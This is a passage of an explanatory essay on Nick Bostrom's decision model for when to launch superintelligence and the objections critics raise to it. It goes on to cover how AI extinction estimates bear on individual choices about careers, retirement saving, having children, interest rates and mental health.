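Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and another year of research would cut it by a tenth, or two percentage points. In the model, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes during that year. Four in five of them would have survived a launch and lived on for centuries, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about two percentage points. The gain and loss are nearly equal, so 20% is close to the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

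In general, if m is the yearly risk of death before the launch, n the yearly risk after a successful one, and r the rate at which the danger falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk of catastrophe reaches

(m − n) / (m + r)

With m at 2.5%, n at 0.07% and the danger falling by 10% a year, for which r is 0.105, this gives 18.6%.

The next table shows how long it is best to wait if there is no discounting, as given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The figure of 31 years replaces a misprint of 14.3 that a reader noticed, as the formula gives 31.4.

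| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best wait before launching advanced AI is short when safety improves very fast, because the danger is soon gone, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. A 3% discount rate lengthens most of these waits. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

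But the model greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay. If everyone faces the same risk every year and has 40 years left on average, one person in 40 must die each year, or about 200 million people. Bostrom's own figure for actual deaths is 170,000 a day, which is 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model has the right average number of years left, but it puts far too many of the deaths in the near future. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of ten years.

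Replacing the constant 2.5% death rate with one that starts at 0.8% and rises as today's population ages can greatly lengthen the best wait. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years instead of eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 16 years instead of 9.4.

Correcting Bostrom's death rate matters less if success would also make life much better, because delay would then deprive healthy people of benefits too. Suppose the discount rate is 3% and life after success is twice as good. An immediate launch is then best if the risk of catastrophe is below 25% with Bostrom's death rate, or below about 16% with the real one.

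Another reader objected that Bostrom hardly considers other ways of living longer, such as ordinary progress in biotechnology. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said technical progress had so far been slow. His paper includes a case in which death rates fall to their post-launch level once AGI exists, before anyone launches it. With a 1.5% discount rate, a 50% risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, and the safety progress described below, the best wait before launch is then about 15 years, or six with a 3% discount rate.

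### A short pause once AGI exists

In the simple timing model, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks safety would more likely jump when AGI first exists, because researchers could test the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could use it to help with the work. After that, progress would slow as the easy problems ran out.

In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. A 20% risk would fall to about 10.5% after 1.3 years and 8% after 6.3 years. On these assumptions, the best pause is less than four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

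The jump in safety also gives a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk of catastrophe is now 20%. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and launch it after 1.3 years of testing, rather than launch it more than five years from now. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then take time before launching it.

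That advice holds only if the jump is real and somebody can use it. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, so the 70% and 25% are guesses. If testing an AGI were no more useful than testing its predecessors, hurrying would only remove years of preparation. Bostrom also says any company's lead over its rivals is a few months, so the leading company couldn't pause for 1.3 years without being overtaken. It would need its rivals or a government to agree.

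A fixed pause doesn't depend on test results, so Bostrom also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. The system's chance of failing each test equals its current risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. One pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are a strong warning. In one example, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. Outcomes improve in both cases because the developer acts on the results, launching early when they are good and waiting when they are bad.

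Pauses can also go wrong in practice. A government might stop civilian work but exempt its military, or a treaty might push development into countries that refused to sign. Computers would keep improving during a long pause, so progress could be more sudden when the pause ended. A pause can also last too long, because on every planned launch day the danger is immediate and the benefits are mostly in the future.

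### Why old and young people differ

Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive a delay. He doesn't calculate the difference by age, but his formula allows it.

The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now would be better for each person than waiting. It is based on average American death rates over the next ten years of life and the assumption that the risk falls by 10% a year. In the last column, life after success is twice as good and people discount the future by 3% a year.

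| Age | Yearly risk of death | Highest risk for launching now, longer life only | Highest risk, longer and better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.014% | None | 11% |
| 30 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.57% | 4.5% | 14% |
| 75 | 4.7% | 30% | 34% |

If success only lengthens life, a 75-year-old should be willing to launch at more than 30 times the risk a 30-year-old would accept. A five-year-old shouldn't want to launch yet even at no risk, because small children are already less likely to die than the healthy 20-year-olds in Bostrom's model. This result is a quirk of the model, but a small child does lose very little by waiting.

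If a successful launch of advanced AI would also make life much better right away, young people should be nearly as willing to launch it as people of 50. A 20-year-old in chronic pain might then reasonably want to launch sooner than a comfortable 60-year-old. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who are poor or miserable.

These differences matter little when the choice is now or never. Someone with 50 years left should accept a risk of up to 96%, and someone with ten years left up to 99%. Young and old would therefore nearly agree in that case, but they disagree when waiting is possible.

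Combining people's interests into one answer about when to launch advanced AI requires a view about fairness. Many economists and philosophers give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the old have little time left and the poor tend to die sooner than the rich.

The opposite result follows from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which someone who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. The old would then gain little from a launch, while the young would risk losing a full life. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people undervalue extra years because they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to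 spend the rest in excellent health.

The study shows that very old people want to go on living, even when they are ill, but not that they would accept a large risk of immediate death in exchange for centuries of youth. Their reluctance to give up even two months of life suggests that many might refuse.

### Whether people would take the gamble

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". He notes that in some of Bostrom's cases, when waiting brings no extra safety and people don't discount the future, an immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk of doom. If the danger falls by even 0.1% a year, the best plan at a 95% risk is to wait 17 years.

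Häggström's stronger objection is that Bostrom measures well-being when he should ask what people want. Suppose someone offered the average person a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Häggström guesses, without survey data, that most people would find the offer absurd even if the chance were 1%. Bostrom agrees that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

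Bostrom's adjustment for the falling value of extra years is meant to capture this reluctance, but it lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. Someone who considers 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should accept a risk of at most 50%, and someone who considers them only a tenth better should accept at most 9%. If people's real preferences are like that, the limit is much lower than Bostrom's figures, even if the facts about AI are the same.

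In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably be extinct by now. The go/no-go rule accepts such a gamble only if the chance of success is above 2.9%, but it would still accept a 5% chance of a 1,400-year life with a 95% chance of extinction. A person could reasonably reject a rule with that result.

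Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a risk without consent. He concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Jan Kulveit similarly objected in the online discussion that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner sets the date and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, and that working out the consequences can help whoever decides.

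That reply defends the calculation but doesn't settle who may decide to take the risk. Surgeons must ask before they operate, however good the odds. Delay is also imposed on people who didn't agree to it, such as a dying woman who would gladly have taken the risk. But most people think it is worse to kill someone who refused a gamble than to fail to save someone who wanted it, and Bostrom's calculation counts those deaths equally.

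Häggström also worries that Bostrom can disown the conclusion as the mere result of a calculation while politicians and company executives use it to justify haste. Bostrom told readers that he considers this way of counting only one element of a more complex ethical view, worth studying separately, as he did with future generations in earlier papers. Habryka answered that the paper often drops this qualification, for example where it says outright that surgery is the right analogy. Readers who know only the phrase about the harbour could easily take it for general advice.

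### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom considers whether caring about relatives changes the result. A grandmother might want AI delayed for her grandchildren's sake, while her daughter might want it launched sooner to save the grandmother. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

Relatives of different ages can have very different limits on the risk they should accept, but caring about one another brings those limits together. By the method used for the table above, a woman of 75 who thinks only of herself should want to launch advanced AI now at any risk of catastrophe up to 30%. The limit for her daughter of 30, if she also thinks only of herself, is 0.8%. If both women care equally about themselves, each other and the older woman's grandson of five, the limit for each is about 13%.

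Existing people may also care about what happens after they die. Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out ordinary wishes, such as the wish that the world not end. Bostrom answered that this belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he has left for later. But a wish for humanity to continue is a preference of people alive today, so it can count even for someone who gives no weight to the interests of people not yet born.

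One reader calculated how much longer people in Bostrom's model could wait to launch advanced AI if they also wanted to help future generations. Without discounting, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they do best to wait eight months, and can then expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and still expect about 1,008 years. Waiting too long does little harm in this model, because nearly all the value lies in the centuries after a successful launch.

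Readers disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to continue. One argued that falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions show that people care mainly about themselves and their living relatives. He also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Habryka replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, and that nearly any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Both can be right, since someone can put their own family first and still give up a few years to keep humanity going. The reader's calculation requires only a modest wish for humanity to continue.

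### Caution and haste from the same premises

If success would give each person 1,400 years of life, each person would lose 1,400 years in an extinction instead of 40. A person who died of ordinary causes just before the launch would lose as much. A longer lifespan therefore increases the losses from launching too early and from waiting by about the same proportion, so even raising the 1,400 years to 14,000 would barely change the best launch date.

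Whether to wait depends on how fast the danger falls compared with how fast people die. At the world's actual death rate, and if success only lengthens life, launching immediately is best if the risk is below about 39% and falls by 1% a year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is 6%, and if it falls by 50% a year, the limit is 1%. The 7.9% from the 2022 calculation is high enough to justify waiting in the second and third cases but not in the first. Two people who agree about everything else in Bostrom's argument can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one thinks safety research is making good progress and the other thinks it is making none.

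They may also disagree about whether a pause would end. Suppose the risk is 20% and a year's pause would cut it to 18%. Without discounting, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 2%, because a permanent ban would deprive nearly everyone of the long life they might have had. Discounting the future raises that threshold several times over, because the lost centuries then count for less.

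Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. They propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would like humanity to build superintelligence eventually. If they are right that the risk is close to 100% and that safety research needs decades, even Bostrom's undiscounted model supports a long delay. In that model, if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 35 years.

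## What the risk gives an individual reason to do

A person can face a large risk and have almost no power to reduce it. Suppose a 30-year-old with 50 years left to live has a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and a whole career of safety work would cut that risk by one part in a million. The risk would fall from 5% to 4.999995%, and the person would gain about 80 seconds of life on average.

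An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and if wearing a seat belt halves it, the gain in survival is 100,000 times the gain from the career. Quitting smoking helps even more. Lifelong smokers die about ten years early on average, and those who quit by 40 avoid losing most of those years.

A higher estimate of the danger barely strengthens the selfish case for the career. Even if AI were certain to kill the 30-year-old tomorrow, cutting that risk by one part in a million would add only 26 minutes to their life expectancy. Removing a hundredth of a 5% risk would add nine days, but probably no one could do that much alone.

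### Other people's lives

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, who made the 2022 calculation, also thought self-interest probably didn't justify a career in AI safety, any more than it justifies working on climate change. But the danger to himself did appeal to his sense of duty, because it made the work a response to a real threat to most people alive, where before it could look like an intellectual hobby that took time away from buying malaria nets.

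The expected benefit of a career that reduces the risk is much larger when it includes other people. If a career cuts a 5% risk by one part in a million for all 8.2 billion people, it saves about 410 lives in expectation. That reduction is only illustrative, and some careers in AI may raise the risk, but few jobs offer a plausible chance of saving hundreds of people.

A tax differs from a career choice because everyone pays and everyone benefits. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost up to $1,200 per American and, on their cautious assumptions, would be worth about $2,000 to each. An American who was the only one to pay $1,200 would get a personal benefit worth less than a thousandth of a cent. A selfish person could therefore support the tax but refuse to donate.

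A single vote also has a tiny effect on the voter's own risk. If it has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would cut everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, voting adds about a sixth of a second to the voter's life expectancy. Across the whole world, the same vote saves about 0.8 of a life in expectation, which is a large benefit for an hour's effort.

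People inside AI companies have more influence than most voters, but they often can't tell how to use it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised Jacob Coxon to consider organising his colleagues before he resigned from Anthropic, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Soares is now glad that Coxon ignored him. Coxon is less sure, and says in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* that he might have done more good by staying to do safety research. He has kept his OpenAI shares, which he agreed were "blood money", but said he would donate them if he thought that would change anything.

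This is the one-in-a-million argument applied to money. It is a fair reason for an ordinary shareholder to keep shares, but a weaker one for Coxon, whose influence comes mostly from his credibility. Fortune (2026) noted that in his original warning he told fellow researchers what to do but gave no advice to anyone else.

### Saving for retirement

A risk that gives someone almost no selfish reason to change careers might still give them a good reason to change how much they save, because they can fully control private choices like saving.

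Soares stopped paying into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, about ten years ago. He now thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity won't last another decade.

Business Insider asked six AI safety researchers, including Soares, how their fears affect their finances. The table combines accounts of their answers from Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and a Swedish report, Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Zvi Mowshowitz blogs as thezvi.

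| Researcher | Estimate of the danger | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
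| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopped about ten years ago |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more |
| Andreas Kirsch | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

These six people's estimates don't determine what they do, though six people are too few to show much about AI researchers in general. Yampolskiy, the most pessimistic, saves money because he would rather not be poor in the 0.1% of futures in which he survives. Saving is reasonable even at his estimate, because the 99.9% risk covers a whole century. If the risk were the same every year, he would have about a one in four chance of surviving it for 20 years.

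The estimates in the middle of the published range are poor reasons to stop saving for retirement, though Soares's is a reasonable one to save less. If a 30-year-old's pension earns 5% a year above inflation, a 10% chance of dying from AI before 65 lowers the average payout as much as cutting the return to about 4.7% would. A 50% chance is equivalent to cutting it to about 2.9%.

Even then, leaving a workplace pension can be a mistake. Many American employers match part of what their staff pay in. With a dollar-for-dollar match the money doubles at once, and someone who takes it out early usually owes a 10% penalty on top of ordinary income tax. This weakens the case for doing what Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, described in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), which was keeping money out of his 401(k) so that he could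 reach it in a disaster.

AI could also leave people alive and rich. Elon Musk thinks it will make retirement saving less important by producing a "universal high income", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at Wharton, replied that greater wealth from AI might not reach everyone. Gleave doesn't count on sharing in it either. He expects that he may struggle to earn a living, so he saves more. He has put some of his savings into companies that could profit from AI, such as the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps around half in broad global share funds. If AI falls short of expectations, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many years of earnings left to make it back.

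Savings are useless to someone killed by AI and nearly useless in the future Musk predicts, but they matter more than usual if AI takes most jobs and its owners keep the profits. Someone might give each of those three futures a 20% chance and a fairly normal retirement the remaining 40%. That person would have a 60% chance of needing savings, including a 20% chance of needing them badly, so it would be odd for them to stop saving.

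A person who fears losing their job to AI has a reason to save more, while a person who fears being killed by it has a reason to save less. Surveys that ask people whether they expect AI to harm them personally can't show which fear they have, because someone who answers yes may be thinking of redundancy, fraud or death. Soares calls himself "an AI kills all humans guy" to distinguish himself from people who worry mainly about jobs.

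### Children, health and the next few years

Krueger has chosen not to have children and has turned down well-paid AI jobs because of his fears. If his estimate of the risk is right, a child born now might well die before starting school, and a prospective parent could reasonably decide against having one for that reason.

The argument against having children is weak at lower odds. A 10% risk of extinction over the next decade would cut an American baby's life expectancy from 79 years to about 71. For most of history roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and few people think their parents were wrong to have them. A couple aged 28 can wait three years to see whether the shortest AI forecasts come true, but a couple aged 40 often can't.

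Anyone who neglects their health because of AI is probably making a mistake. If quitting smoking at 40 normally adds nine years of life, and AI has a 50% chance of killing the smoker before those years begin, quitting still adds four and a half years on average. Successful AI might cure lung cancer, which would make quitting less valuable, but the smoker has to live long enough to get the cure. The prospect of advanced AI is also a reason to drive carefully now, because its medicine might greatly extend the lives of people who survive until then. If survivors could live another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, cutting the risk of dying before that medicine arrives by one percentage point would add up to 14 years to life expectancy. Without such medicine, the same cut would add about five months for someone with 40 years left.

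Short timelines are a reason to enjoy some pleasures sooner. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they were taking an extra, very expensive holiday and weren't saving for their children's college education. Joshua Clymer had left Columbia for a gap year at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to return. He saw little point in studying for two more years for a job that AI might soon do.

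These choices differ in how much a person loses if the forecast is wrong. A family that takes a holiday early has still had the holiday. A student who leaves university may be able to return a few years later. Parents who have saved nothing when an 18-year-old wants to enrol can't easily recover the lost years of investment growth. Someone who puts substantial weight on both short and long timelines should first make the changes that risk little and are easy to reverse.

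### What interest rates suggest

If many people expected to die soon, or to become very rich, they would have less reason to save. Fewer people would lend and more would borrow, so interest rates would rise. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to ask whether investors expect transformative AI.

They start from a standard equation for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

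r = ρ + σg

In the Ramsey rule, the real interest rate is ρ + σg, where ρ is how much people discount the future, including because they might die, g is the expected growth rate of the economy, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add about five percentage points to the rate by raising ρ.

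Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. The researchers concluded that investors gave little weight to either explosive growth or extinction in the next 30 to 50 years, and decisively rejected AI timelines under ten years. If these outcomes were in fact likely, they wrote, the market was badly wrong, and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

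In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates, measured by yields on inflation-linked bonds, tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. The data points overlap in time and the four economies move together, so this evidence is weaker than the number of points suggests. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of this analysis, adds inflation forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar link.

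Evidence on the risk of death is thinner, because there is no market data from a period when the risk of extinction clearly changed. But studies of individuals support the idea that people save and invest less when they expect shorter lives. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less.

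Caleb Maresca of New York University has since challenged the prediction about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes his model, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the return on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If he is right, investors could expect AI to transform the economy even when bond yields are low. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) had earlier objected that growth "is not really one thing". Growth that brings new goods, such as a treatment for ageing, might give people a reason to save money to buy them.

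The prediction about extinction has a different problem. One reader of the original argument doubted that anyone borrows heavily because they expect doomsday, since they would still owe the money if it didn't come. It makes sense to plan for the futures in which planning makes a difference. Yampolskiy gives this as his reason for saving, and four of Business Insider's six researchers still save. If people who put the chance of extinction at 70% or more don't save less, bond prices may be a poor guide to what investors believe. Bond prices are even harder to interpret because, as Chow and his co-authors accept, the risk of a catastrophe that leaves survivors can lower interest rates by making people save for emergencies.

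The test also could not easily detect a moderate risk. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade would add only about one percentage point to the real rate. The American 30-year real rate rose by more than that between March and December 2022, when central banks were fighting inflation. It had reached about 2.5% by the end of 2024, but government borrowing could explain the rise just as well as AI could. The test is best at ruling out a widespread, confident belief among investors that AI will soon cause explosive growth, though Maresca's model casts doubt on even that use.

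### Dwelling on one's own death

When Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Axios described an online panic among people who hadn't known that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction. The journalist Taylor Lorenz told Fortune that vague warnings like his would increase public fear and produce "terrible policy". Readers of the 2022 calculation had already argued about how such estimates affect people who take them seriously.

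One reader felt queasy about telling people in detail how they might die, even if it was true. He feared it would make them less playful and imaginative, and so lead them to choose worse careers and projects. He thought AI safety was still so poorly understood that it needed people who could explore many possibilities, and that a general who obsessed over his own death would make more mistakes. He was less sure that this applied to scientists on something like the Manhattan Project, who might work harder if the danger felt real.

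AISafetyIsNotLongtermist had the opposite worry, that people neglected AI safety because it seemed strange, abstract and remote. Another reader's reaction supports this. She had known about the risk for some time, but the post made her feel for the first time that it could happen to her. Feeling a danger can stop people from ignoring it, but it doesn't make their estimate of it more accurate.

The more serious objection concerned mental health. A reader said that some young people he had met in the effective altruism movement seemed more likely to die by suicide or through risky behaviour in the next decade than in a global catastrophe. He suspected a link between poor mental health and a preoccupation with extinction, but called this an intuition. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist shared the concern, which had been his biggest hesitation about publishing, and was open to the argument that the post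 had done more harm than good. He told anyone frightened by it that 3.7% over 30 years wasn't very high and that dying young wasn't very likely. One reader, though, found even the ordinary 5% risk frightening.

Nobody in that discussion had data on whether thinking about AI risk causes depression, and people who are already anxious may be drawn to the subject. Either way, a person in despair can greatly lower their own risk of suicide by getting help from a doctor or a friend, while hours of worry do nothing to lower the risk from AI.

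Soares, who thinks the danger is much greater than 3.7%, doesn't recommend despair either. In Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı*, a Turkish report of his interview, he says that individuals have always lived with the threat of plague and war, and that all anyone can do is their best while trying to live well. He also recalls a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wrote that if an atomic bomb is coming, people should be playing tennis instead of cowering, though Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for a treaty.
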